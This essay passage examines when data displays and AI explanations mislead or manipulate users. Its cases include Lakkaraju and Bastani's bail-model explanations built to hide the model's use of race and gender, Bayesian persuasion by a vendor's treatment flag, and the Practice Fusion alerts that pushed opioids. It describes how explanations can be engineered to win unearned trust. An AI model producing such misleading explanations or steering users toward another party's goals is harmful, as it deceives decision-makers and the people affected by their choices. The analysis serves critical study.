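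Most of these accounts assume a human manipulator and require an intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes the weaker condition that the influence not be accidental. The news site's software would meet this condition, since it shows readers the cut-off chart because of how earlier readers responded.

### An explanation that leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built misleading explanations of a model to see whether people would trust it. The model was meant to help American judges decide which defendants to release on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most clearly wanted it to leave out race and gender, and they most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

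Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 released defendants to train a model that did the opposite, relying on race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who paid no rent as risky. The model predicted correctly in 83 percent of test cases.

They explained the model using a program that searches for a short list of if-then rules that give the same predictions. To make the explanation misleading, they removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender. They could also give the search a bonus for including the facts the students approved of. *Fidelity* here means the share of test cases in which the explanation and the model give the same output, which doesn't guarantee that they do so for the same reasons.

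Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two approved facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
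| Explanation with the two approved facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10 and 88 percent is too large to be due to chance. The students trusted the model because of a misleading explanation, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them in the instructions that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The researchers didn't ask whether students thought the model used race. But the reasons students gave for their answers were mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, so those who saw neither probably believed that the model ignored both.

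An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. Suppose everyone in the north of a town belongs to one race and everyone in the south to another. A model that judges defendants by race and an explanation that refers only to their addresses will agree on every case. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such explanations can exist by constructing an example in which a permitted feature and a forbidden one always have the same value.

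The other six students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to show that exploring explanations protects users, but the result is what one would expect if the omission had caused the misplaced trust.

Lakkaraju and Bastani meant to mislead, but a company could produce the same explanation without intending to mislead anyone. It might forbid any mention of race in text that customers see, or generate many explanations and keep the one with the highest trust ratings.

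### The accounts applied to four displays

The bail explanation can be compared with three other displays: a chart whose designer typed 50 instead of 0 for the start of the axis, the news site's chart, and the trained faces that Hilgard and colleagues showed beside loan applications.

| Account | Axis typed wrongly | Chart tuned for clicks | Explanation without race | Trained face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
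| Deception, by the behavioural test | No | Yes, if the false belief earns the clicks | Yes | Not established |
| Carroll and colleagues' four features | Covert and possibly harmful, with no incentive or intent | Incentive and covertness; intent and harm open to dispute | All four, if a company used it to sell the model | Incentive to influence; covertness unclear; decisions improved |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if tuning can count as intending | Yes | Depends on what users must be unaware of |
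| Indifference to reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Deception or exploited weakness | No | Yes, if it works by false belief or by a habit of judging bars by eye | Yes | Only if the face works on an automatic reaction |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | No | Doubtful, since the software aims only at clicks | Yes | Doubtful, since training aimed at correct decisions |

So far, the typing error is only misleading. But if the designer notices it and leaves it because the chart is good for business, she is letting readers form a false belief that suits her. Some philosophers would call this deception by omission.

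The accounts agree about the explanation that omits race because Lakkaraju and Bastani made it to win trust that the model didn't deserve. The case would be harder to classify if a company had produced the same explanation by following a rule against mentioning race. The explanation would mislead users just as much, but Renzo's account would not apply because nobody would have intended to interfere with their reasoning.

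#### The face and the self-reports

The faces are the hardest case. They clearly affected decisions, yet 83 percent of the people who saw them said they had relied on the data at least as much as on the advice.

These reports could be accurate. An officer might lean towards approving a loan, notice the face looks gloomy, and go back to the file. She finds a high interest rate she had overlooked and refuses the loan because of it. The face changed her decision only by prompting her to look again, so she is right to say she relied on the data. A colleague who asked "Are you sure?" would have had the same effect, and few people would call that manipulation.

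The worry is that the gloomy face put her off the applicant directly, and she then picked out something in the file to justify a refusal. She would give the same answer to the survey and sincerely believe it. Participants in the early rounds were evidently open to this kind of influence, since they did worse with arbitrary faces than people who saw no face at all. On the hidden-influence account, it would matter that they knew the face was an algorithm's advice but not what its expressions meant.

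An experiment could help distinguish these readings by showing officers gloomy faces beside clearly strong applications. Officers who only take a second look should find nothing wrong and still approve most of them. If approvals fell sharply and officers cited ordinary details in the file as problems, the face would be doing more than prompting them to check.

On Klenk's account, whether a display is manipulative doesn't depend on the outcome. The training procedure rewarded any face that led to a correct decision, whether or not the person could see from it why the decision was correct. But a plain light that turned red for risky loans would be designed with the same indifference to the officer's reasons, so on this account it would be manipulative too, even with its purpose printed underneath.

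## Whose goals the display serves

A light that turns red for risky loans needs a cut-off, and whoever sets the cut-off decides whom the light helps. The bank in the earlier example should refuse any applicant whose risk of default is above 20 percent. A broker who earns a commission on approvals would prefer a light that stays green up to 60 percent. Both lights could use the same accurate estimate of risk, and an officer who knew the cut-off would learn something true from either. But the broker's light would be green at both 10 percent and 50 percent, so it couldn't help her tell those risks apart.

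The *system goal* is what designers or a training procedure optimised the display for, whatever its owner says. The *user goal* is what the user is trying to achieve with the decision. A display is aligned with its user if changes that advance the system goal also advance the user goal. Alignment is a separate requirement from faithfulness. The pilot's altered dial gives a false reading to help her keep the craft level, while the broker's light is accurate but works against the bank.

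Goals can come apart in three ways:

- The system optimises a poor proxy for what the user wants.
- It assumes one goal for users who want different things.
- It serves another party.

Better measurement can fix a poor proxy, and adjustable settings can accommodate differences between users. Neither will help if the display serves someone else's goals, because a vendor can also use more precise measurements of users to steer them more effectively.

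### Poor proxies

Hilgard and colleagues' training counted every wrong loan decision equally, which doesn't suit a bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. A loan officer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve anyone with a default risk below 50 percent, but one who wants to make money for the bank should approve only applicants below 20 percent. If designers trained an officer's display to maximise correct decisions, it would be working as intended when she approved an applicant with a 35 percent risk, even though the bank should expect to lose money on that loan.

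Accuracy can also be a poor proxy when errors cost the same, as Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, argue. Their software helps people classify an image by showing two labelled examples beside it, one from each class. Someone judging a chest X-ray, for instance, sees one X-ray of healthy lungs and one of pneumonia. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the examples:

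- *Neutral* selection shows the most similar example from each class.
- *Persuasive* selection starts from a model's prediction. It shows the most similar example from the predicted class and the least similar one from the other class.

Participants never saw the prediction itself, but persuasive selection made it easy to follow because one example looked much like the image in question and the other looked very different.

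A model that classifies well may still have a poor sense of what looks similar to a person. Liu and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers which of two images looked more like a third, and collected 4,000 such judgments for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for X-rays. They then trained one model on the correct labels alone and another on the labels and the judgments together. New participants, none of them recruited for medical training, classified images with the help of each model's examples:

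| Task | What the model learned from | Accuracy with neutral examples | Accuracy with persuasive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly or moth | Labels | 60.5% | 79.5% |
| Butterfly or moth | Labels and similarity judgments | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| Pneumonia or healthy | Labels | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| Pneumonia or healthy | Labels and similarity judgments | 79.1% | 90.0% |

With randomly chosen examples, participants scored 77.5 percent on butterflies and moths and 65.9 percent on X-rays. They scored lower on the insects with neutral examples from the labels-only model than with random ones, although that model classified 97.5 percent of the images correctly by itself.

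Persuasive selection did better in every row, but only because the model was usually right. When the prediction is wrong, it picks the most similar example from the wrong class and the least similar example from the right one. Liu and colleagues warn that this could lead to over-reliance or even work as an attack on the user. They used persuasive selection to test their models and advise against using it in practice.

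A rough calculation suggests how much damage a wrong prediction would do. Suppose the X-ray model is right 97 percent of the time, and people follow its persuasive examples equally often whether it is right or wrong. To reach 90 percent accuracy, they must follow the model about 93 percent of the time, so they would be right on only about 7 percent of the images it gets wrong. If the model's accuracy fell below about 84 percent, for instance at a hospital with a different scanner, people would do better with neutral examples, provided that those still led to 79 percent accuracy. They might not, because a model that misjudges an image may also choose poor examples for it.

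Neutral examples don't depend on the model's prediction, so they leave the user a chance to disagree with it. Someone who wants only the most correct answers might prefer persuasive examples, but she would get more right by accepting the model's answer without looking at any examples. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a display serves a doctor who looks at examples to catch the model's mistakes.

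### Users who want different things

A single cut-off can suit one patient and fail another. If needless treatment is exactly as bad for one patient as a missed illness, she should take a drug when the chance that she needs it is above 50 percent. If a missed illness would be four times as bad as needless treatment for another patient, he should take the drug when the chance is above 20 percent. When both have a 35 percent chance of needing it, a flag set at 50 percent stays off for both, which is wrong for the second patient. A display that showed the probability would suit both patients but leave the doctor more to do.

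Kale notes that researchers who run experiments on charts usually set participants' goals through instructions and bonuses. One exception is a study of displays that predict bus arrival times, in which Fernandes and colleagues surveyed riders about their preferences before deciding how to reward good choices. A rider on the way to a job interview will accept a longer wait at the stop than one who is meeting a friend, so an app that shows a single best time to leave favors one rider's goals over the other's.

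Some decision processes are meant to give people room to disagree. Kale discusses participatory budgeting, in which city residents vote on how to divide public money among local projects. Two residents can read the same chart of costs and benefits in the same way and vote differently because one cares more about parks and the other about roads. Kale argues that in such cases, arguments about values matter at least as much as facts about the projects. Software that ranked the projects by one overall score would settle part of the argument about values before the vote.

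Users themselves may also be unsure of the stakes. Kale gives the example of medical practitioners labelling images for cancer diagnosis in a study that didn't specify how serious each error would be. People then tend to fall back on what they already believed or usually do. If they ignore a display, the experimenter can't tell whether they misread it or wanted something it didn't help with. Kale recommends using methods from behavioural economics to measure what people want from a decision.

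### Persuasion by information

A vendor can influence a doctor without giving her a false belief. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how far a sender can influence a rational receiver just by choosing what information the receiver gets. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must report the results honestly to a judge. The judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, yet she convicts 60 percent of defendants.

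The same numbers apply to a medical flag. Of every 100 patients with a certain condition, 30 need a drug and 70 don't. The doctor considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she treats a patient when the probability of need is at least 50 percent. A vendor supplies software that can identify exactly which patients need the drug, and the vendor earns money from each treatment.

With no display, the doctor knows only that each of her 100 patients has a 30 percent chance of needing the drug. She treats nobody and is right about the 70 who don't need it. If the software showed her exactly who needs the drug, she would treat those 30 and be right about all 100.

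The vendor does best with a flag that covers all 30 patients who need the drug and 30 of the 70 who don't. Half of the 60 flagged patients need it, so a doctor who knows how the flag works puts the probability at 50 percent and treats them all. None of the 40 unflagged patients needs the drug, so she doesn't treat them.

| Display | Patients treated | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
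| Vendor's flag | 60 | 70 |
| Full information | 30 | 100 |

With the flag, the vendor's sales rise from zero to 60, while the doctor is right exactly as often as before. Her errors change from 30 patients missing a drug they need to 30 patients taking one they don't need.

#### Why 60 is the limit

If the vendor flagged one more healthy patient, only 30 of the 61 flagged patients, about 49 percent, would need the drug. The doctor would stop treating flagged patients, and sales would fall to zero. If the vendor left out one patient who needs the drug, it would also have to leave out a healthy one to keep the probability at 50 percent, and it would sell 58 treatments.

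The general rule follows from a simple limit. Let p be the share of patients who need the drug, t the probability at which the doctor treats, and q the share the vendor flags. At least a fraction t of the flagged patients must need the drug, and the flagged patients who need it can't outnumber all those who do. So q × t ≤ p, and

largest share treated = p ÷ t = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

This holds when p is below t. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a more general version for any number of states and actions. Bayes' rule requires a receiver's posterior beliefs to average out to her prior, and here they do, since 0.6 × 50 percent + 0.4 × 0 percent = 30 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can produce any spread of beliefs with that average, so he chooses the one that leads to the actions he likes best.

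They also prove that for any signal the sender might design, a plain recommendation would serve him equally well, and the receiver would follow it. A vendor could therefore replace a detailed chart with the word "treat" and lose nothing, although the doctor would benefit from any detail that helped her tell the 60 flagged patients apart.

The flag has no value to the doctor. When it is off, she does what she would have done anyway, and when it is on, treating and not treating are equally good. This would still be true if the vendor also cared about correct decisions but valued each one slightly less than a sale. Flagging a healthy patient would still gain it more than it lost, so it would choose the same flag. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can even reduce how much the sender reveals.

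A test of the doctor's beliefs would also find nothing wrong. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) points out that a rational receiver's beliefs are well calibrated. If the doctor gives a group of patients a 50 percent chance of needing the drug, half of them do need it. The flag isn't misleading, so it can't be deceptive. Whether it is manipulative depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

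Withholding information can also serve the public. Kamenica suggests that Google could reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy information about traffic. Each driver would like to know the fastest road, but if they all knew it, they would all take it and congest it.

### What the flag example assumes

The doctor is guaranteed to do no worse than she would without a display only if several assumptions hold.

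**She and the vendor agree on how common the need is.** Suppose she believes that 40 patients in 100 need the drug, when the true number is 30. Without a display, she still treats nobody. But the vendor can now flag two-thirds of the healthy patients, because she would expect the flagged group to include 40 who need the drug and 40 who don't. She then treats about 77 patients and makes about 53 correct decisions, compared with 70 without a display. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies how such disagreements change what a sender can gain. In one of its examples, a politician designs a policy trial to make a bureaucrat work harder, which no trial can do if both start with the same beliefs. The sender may also lack information. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants but not how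 many are guilty. Similarly, a vendor might know how often doctors prescribe a drug but not how often patients need it.

**The doctor knows the rule behind the flag.** If she wrongly believes that the software flags only patients who need the drug, the vendor can flag all 100 patients and she will treat them all, though only 30 need it. This assumption is the hardest to defend for medical software, where a doctor may see thousands of alerts without learning how their criteria were chosen.

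**The vendor sticks to the rule.** In the model, the sender commits to a way of producing information before he sees the case. Kamenica notes that American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and that schools publish their grading policies. Software that applies a fixed rule to every patient is also a kind of commitment, but the vendor can change the rule in an update. Suppose the doctor suspects that the vendor ignores its rule for a random third of patients and flags them all. She then calculates that only about 41 percent of flagged patients need the drug, so she treats nobody. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes the same problem for a central bank whose reports a firm no longer takes at face value. A vendor can therefore profit from a reputation for consistency even if the rule doesn't help the doctor.

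**The vendor knows what the doctor wants.** Robertson points out that the courtroom example treats convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally bad, though people tend to find wrongful conviction worse. He finds that the prosecutor gains from persuasion even if the judge is extremely averse to wrongful conviction, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate her aversion. Likewise, if needless treatment is four times as bad as a missed illness, the doctor treats only patients who are at least 80 percent likely to be ill, so the vendor can flag at most 7 healthy patients along with the 30 who need the drug. A vendor that underestimated her caution and flagged 60 patients would sell nothing.

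The remaining assumptions matter less. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is exactly indifferent does what the sender prefers. If the doctor instead refused to treat at exactly 50 percent, the vendor would flag 29 healthy patients and sell 59 treatments. The same reasoning also applies if the software's best test is imperfect, with the test's result in place of the patient's true need.

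### What the user can check

The example also assumes that the doctor has no other source of information. Suppose instead that she can find out whether a patient needs the drug by spending a few minutes on the patient's record. She could then get all 100 patients right by checking only the 60 flagged ones. The flag, which was useless to her without the records, would save her 40 checks.

Kale uses this kind of difference to analyse the people who provide displays. A provider's goals, and whether the user can see the underlying data, determine what the user can trust a display for. Kale describes three situations.

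With *open information*, both parties have access to the same source. A data scientist who summarises sales figures for her boss has good reason to be accurate, since he can check her charts and she depends on his trust. Kale suggests that visualization researchers have mostly studied cases like this. Access protects users only if they have the time and skill to check the source. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may have access to every record and still rely on the flag.

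*Privileged access* means that only the provider can see the data. Kale's example is an internet service provider that reports its broadband coverage to a government agency. If the agency is looking for neighbourhoods with unfairly poor service, the company benefits from charts that make them hard to find. A chart of average speed across a whole city could be accurate and still hide them. Kale proposes comparing what the provider and the user each stand to gain in every possible state of the world. Where those gains differ most, one can expect the provider to choose a display that hides the difference. He thinks this comparison could eventually support enforceable standards against deceptive charts, but he hasn't tested it on real displays.

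Several providers may also compete for the same user, as political groups do on social media, but competition doesn't guarantee that the truth comes out. Suppose an insurer that pays for the drug wants as few treatments as possible and can add its own information to the vendor's flag. Pointing out the 30 flagged patients who don't need the drug would halve the number of treatments, but the insurer would gain more by identifying just one patient who certainly does. Only 29 of the other 59 flagged patients need the drug, which is less than half, so the doctor would treat one patient instead of 60 and leave 29 without a drug they need. The vendor might respond by revealing more, and a longer contest could bring out more of the truth.

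Kale's analysis also applies inside an organisation. He imagines a school district leader who shows a principal evidence about two curricula. One leads to slightly more learning and the other costs much less. The leader can choose evidence that favours whichever option is best for her own standing, or evidence that helps everyone involved reach the best overall result. The chart could be accurate in either case, so the principal would need to know what the leader wanted before deciding how much weight to give it.

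### Practice Fusion

A criminal case in the United States involved a vendor that sold influence over a medical display. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' health records. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that the software was supported by advertising and reached about 30,000 practices. Practice Fusion also took money from drug companies to create alerts that appeared while a doctor was working on a patient's record.

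The company admitted the details in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), where its client appears as "Pharma Co. X". According to RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*, Reuters identified the client as Purdue Pharma. Purdue made extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that are appropriate only in limited circumstances. In early discussions, the companies considered a tool to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they dropped it and developed an alert to increase sales.

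Practice Fusion's staff calculated that the alert would bring the client 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, or about six to eight times the alert's cost. The client agreed to pay $959,700, and its marketing staff helped design the alert and asked that it list extended-release opioids among the treatment options.

#### What doctors saw

The programme began in July 2016 and consisted of three alerts. One prompted doctors to record a pain score. Another suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had a diagnosis of chronic pain or had twice scored at least 4 out of 10 within three months. The last prompted doctors to make a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu of options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy", with short-acting and extended-release drugs in brackets.

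Every item on the menu was a real option for some patient in pain. The alerts also responded to scores and diagnoses that doctors had entered, so a test comparing the display with its input might have found nothing false. But the menu listed the options "on equal footing with each other". In guidelines published in March 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alerts but left the recommendations out. As a result, extended-release opioids appeared as an option even for patients with less than severe pain and patients who had never taken an opioid.

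The programme's official purpose differed from the system's goal. The contract included promises to follow national guidelines and not to encourage use of the client's products. Notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for the client's drugs, with the word "appropriately" in capitals. A Practice Fusion employee later reported that the client repeatedly described "Rx lift", meaning increased prescriptions, as the main objective.

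The flag example assumed a doctor who knew the vendor's rule and interests. Practice Fusion's users were in a weaker position because, according to RACmonitor, the alerts looked like unbiased medical information. A doctor who took the menu for neutral clinical advice could reasonably have inferred that all the listed options were suitable for her patient.

#### Effects and settlement

The alerts appeared about 230 million times before they ended in spring 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice says doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. That comparison alone can't show how many prescriptions the alerts caused, because doctors who saw more patients in pain would have received more alerts and probably prescribed more opioids anyway.

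At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told the client that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared. Those patients may have been the hardest to treat, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs were less effective. But the two companies also had reports of a shift towards extended-release opioids, which was the programme's aim, and they kept the programme running. A lawyer for the client had reservations at the meeting and considered a pause. The materials that Practice Fusion then sent for legal review didn't explain the programme's commercial purpose.

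In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds for the opioid scheme. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations about 13 other alerts that drug companies had sponsored and about false statements Practice Fusion made to get its software certified. The company admitted the opioid scheme, but no court ruled on the other allegations. Allscripts, which had since bought Practice Fusion, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the conduct predated the purchase.

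Practice Fusion also had to publish documents about the scheme and hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before release. A reviewer who checked only for false statements could have approved the pain menu. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to compare the menu with the treatment guidelines and ask what the client was paying for.

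## What opt-in and disclosure can justify

Practice Fusion showed doctors pain alerts that looked like neutral medical advice, although a drug company had paid for the alerts. Suppose a vendor instead tells doctors what it designed its display to achieve, lets them decide whether to use it, and lets them switch it off at any time. A doctor who accepts these terms may still have grounds for complaint.

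Hilgard and colleagues set two conditions for displays trained on human responses. The system's goals should match the user's, and users should know what they reveal about how they think. They explain the second condition in an earlier version of their paper. A system has to learn people's biases before it can correct them, and that information can harm people if it is mishandled. For instance, a bank that trained a display on its own loan officers could learn which facial expressions make each of them approve a loan. Neither condition requires that users agree to the display or be able to refuse it.

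### The argument from consent

Adding agreement gives a stronger defence:

1. The user knows what the designers optimised the display for and how the software alters it.
2. She freely agrees to use it.
3. She can withdraw at any time.
4. An influence doesn't manipulate a person if she understands it, freely accepts it and can end it.
5. Therefore the display doesn't manipulate her.

Whether a display can manipulate users who know about it, have agreed to it and can opt out depends on how manipulation is defined. If manipulation has to be hidden, these conditions rule it out almost by definition. On Klenk's account they don't, because a designer can disclose everything and still not care whether the display reveals any reasons to the user.

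A smoker might ask a friend to make her feel guilty whenever she lights up. The guilt would work on her as it did on Janice, whose father used it to keep her away from New York. The smoker's request arguably makes the pressure acceptable without changing what kind of pressure it is. A defender of opt-in displays could therefore settle for the weaker conclusion that the display doesn't wrong the user.

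Even then, it doesn't follow that the display helps her. The doctor with the vendor's drug flag could have agreed to use it and been free to switch it off, and it would still have been useless to her.

### What the user has to know

"Disclosure" can refer to four different pieces of information. For the pilot whose dial exaggerates tilt, they would be:

| What the designer discloses | What the pilot hears | What she can do with it |
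|---|---|---|
| That the software alters the display | "This dial doesn't always match the sensor" | Ask why, or check another instrument |
| The goal | "We want you to judge the tilt correctly" | Compare this goal with her own |
| The method | "The needle moves 1.67 times as far as the craft tilts" | Work out the true angle |
| The model of her biases | "The software estimates that you perceive 60 percent of a tilt" | Dispute the estimate, and ask who else can see it |

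Telling her only part of this can make her beliefs less accurate. When the craft tilts by 10 degrees, the dial shows 16.7 and she perceives 10, which is correct. If she learns only that the dial multiplies the tilt by 1.67, she may divide what she perceives by 1.67 and conclude that the tilt is 6 degrees. If she learns only that she perceives 0.6 of the displayed tilt, she may divide by 0.6 and conclude that it is 16.7. Each disclosure is true, but she needs both to see that the dial's exaggeration already cancels her underestimate.

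A disclosed goal also has to be the real one. Practice Fusion could have told doctors that its alerts supported better pain care, which was the programme's official purpose. A doctor who agreed on that basis would not have agreed to a tool for selling opioids.

Few people read long explanations. *Transparent by choice*, a study of online defaults, criticizes current practice for surrounding a decision with convoluted legal information. A bank that accurately describes its loan display on page 30 of a contract has disclosed the method but taught its officers little about it.

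### Principles for persuasive technology

Hilgard and colleagues refer designers to an older set of guidelines. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, proposed eight principles for products that people build in order to change attitudes or behaviour:

- The intended outcome should be one that would be ethical without the technology, or without any persuasion.
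- The motives should be ones that would be ethical behind ordinary persuasion.
- Designers must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably predict.
- They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
- They must closely examine any product that passes personal information to a third party.
- They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would "significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal".
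- The product must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
- Designers should never try to persuade people of something they wouldn't consent to be persuaded of themselves.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe these principles as something like risk factors. A design that breaks one deserves a closer look, and each further breach makes it more likely that something is wrong. For example, they don't condemn a father who smokes just for building a device to persuade his son to quit when he wouldn't accept such persuasion himself.

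The exception to disclosure is the weakest part of the scheme, because it lets designers judge whether their own goals are ethical enough to justify secrecy. A bank could say that it wants correct loan decisions and that its faces would work less well if loan officers understood them. The officers would then have agreed to something they didn't understand, so the argument from consent would fail.

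Designers can ask permission and still keep some secrecy. Patients in a drug trial agree in advance not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A pilot could similarly agree to let the software vary her dial within stated limits, as long as it tells her the settings after each flight. She would know the goal and the worst case, but not the setting at any given moment.

The rule against misinforming has no exception. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to reduce the chance that she develops an eating disorder. They object that she may learn the truth from another source and then distrust all such devices. The altered dial carries the same risk, since a pilot who discovers the exaggeration for herself may stop trusting instruments that are accurate.

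In *And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?*, Spahn (2011) starts from the ethics of communication and places persuasion somewhere between manipulating people and convincing them. On that view, a user's agreement to a persuasive display does not settle how close to manipulation the display may come.

### Defaults that people knew about

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's exception matters only if disclosure weakens an influence. Researchers have tested this mainly with *defaults*, options that take effect if a person does nothing, such as a pre-ticked box. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

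In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested that claim with hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Participants were randomly given a version with answers already ticked, either for prolonging life or for comfort. Some learned this before they began, along with the fact that other people had received the opposite answers. The rest learned it only after finishing. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

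The participants were university alumni and newspaper readers, about 50 years old on average. The paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027. The table shows how often they chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When people answered | Comfort ticked in advance | Prolonging life ticked in advance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they knew about the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
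| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| On a blank form, after learning what had happened | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

A little more than half of the effect remained after the warning. The evidence is solid only for the average across treatments, since dialysis was the only individual treatment with a statistically significant difference. The defaults made no difference to how people answered a broader question about the overall goal of care. More than three-quarters preferred comfort, whichever default their form had. Perhaps defaults have less influence on people who have already made up their minds.

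Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, gave each of 498 students €10 and invited them to spend some of it on retiring carbon emission permits. Students who saw no default gave €1.82 on average, and those who saw an €8 default gave €2.95. Other groups saw the same default with a message. They gave €3.04 when told that the default might influence them, €2.92 when told that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and €2.85 when told both.

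The differences among the groups with a default could easily be due to chance, but this doesn't prove that disclosure has no effect. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95 percent range for the first message's effect, from a loss of about €0.55 to a gain of about €0.73. The message could therefore have removed nearly half of the default's €1.13 effect without the experiment detecting it. Only about 40 students saw each of the other two messages, so their results are even less certain. *Transparent by choice* reports that people complied with digital defaults more often when those who set them volunteered their purpose.

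Studies of AI persuasion support the same conclusion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. They moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels. Such labels identify a message's author without disclosing the sender's aims.

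Fabio Carrella and colleagues tested a more specific warning for personalised messages in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, also from 2025. They told people that an advertisement had been matched to their personality, but the matched advertisements kept a persuasive advantage.

### What a persisting effect shows about consent

These results undermine one excuse for secrecy. If a default still works after people learn about it, the designer didn't need to hide it, and Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's exception doesn't apply. Loewenstein and colleagues reasonably conclude that defaults may not depend on deceit.

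Following a disclosed default does not show that a person consented to its influence. The completed form would look the same whether they read the warning and were happy to go along, ignored it, or tried to correct for the default and failed, as people do when they keep misjudging a chart with a cut-off axis after a warning.

In the warned group, about one answer in ten depended on which form a person happened to receive. These people had agreed to complete a form with answers already ticked, and they were free to change those answers. But it's hard to say that they agreed to let chance decide whether they would ask for a feeding tube, especially as none of them could tell whether their own answer had been affected.

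Letting a user withdraw doesn't necessarily remove a display's effects. When people who learned about the default afterwards could answer again on the blank form, an 11-point difference remained. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the ticked answers may have changed how people thought about the choice. Some may simply have repeated their earlier answers. In either case, an "off" switch protects a user's future decisions better than the ones she has already made.

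A user's data may also keep affecting a surrogate after she withdraws her agreement. If designers trained the surrogate on many users' decisions, removing the influence of her answers would require retraining it without them.

A better test of consent would show people how the default changed their choices and ask whether they wanted to keep those choices. An experimenter could also describe the two forms in advance and let people pick one. If most people who wanted comfort picked the form with comfort ticked, the default would be helping them do what they had already decided to do.

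### When disclosure makes advice worse

Unlike a default, an adviser might respond to a warning. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave people worse off.

In the experiment, which Cain details in his doctoral dissertation, 147 students estimated the value of the coins in six jars. The jars held $18.16 on average. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for accurate answers. Others were advisers, who examined each jar closely and sent an estimator a suggested value. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In two other groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. A note in large bold type disclosed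 this to the estimators in only one of those two groups.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

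Advisers inflated their advice by $7.10 above their private estimates with disclosure, compared with $3.32 without it. Estimators moved somewhat further from the advice when there was disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied so widely that the typical error grew. The increase in error is statistically significant, while the differences in pay are borderline.

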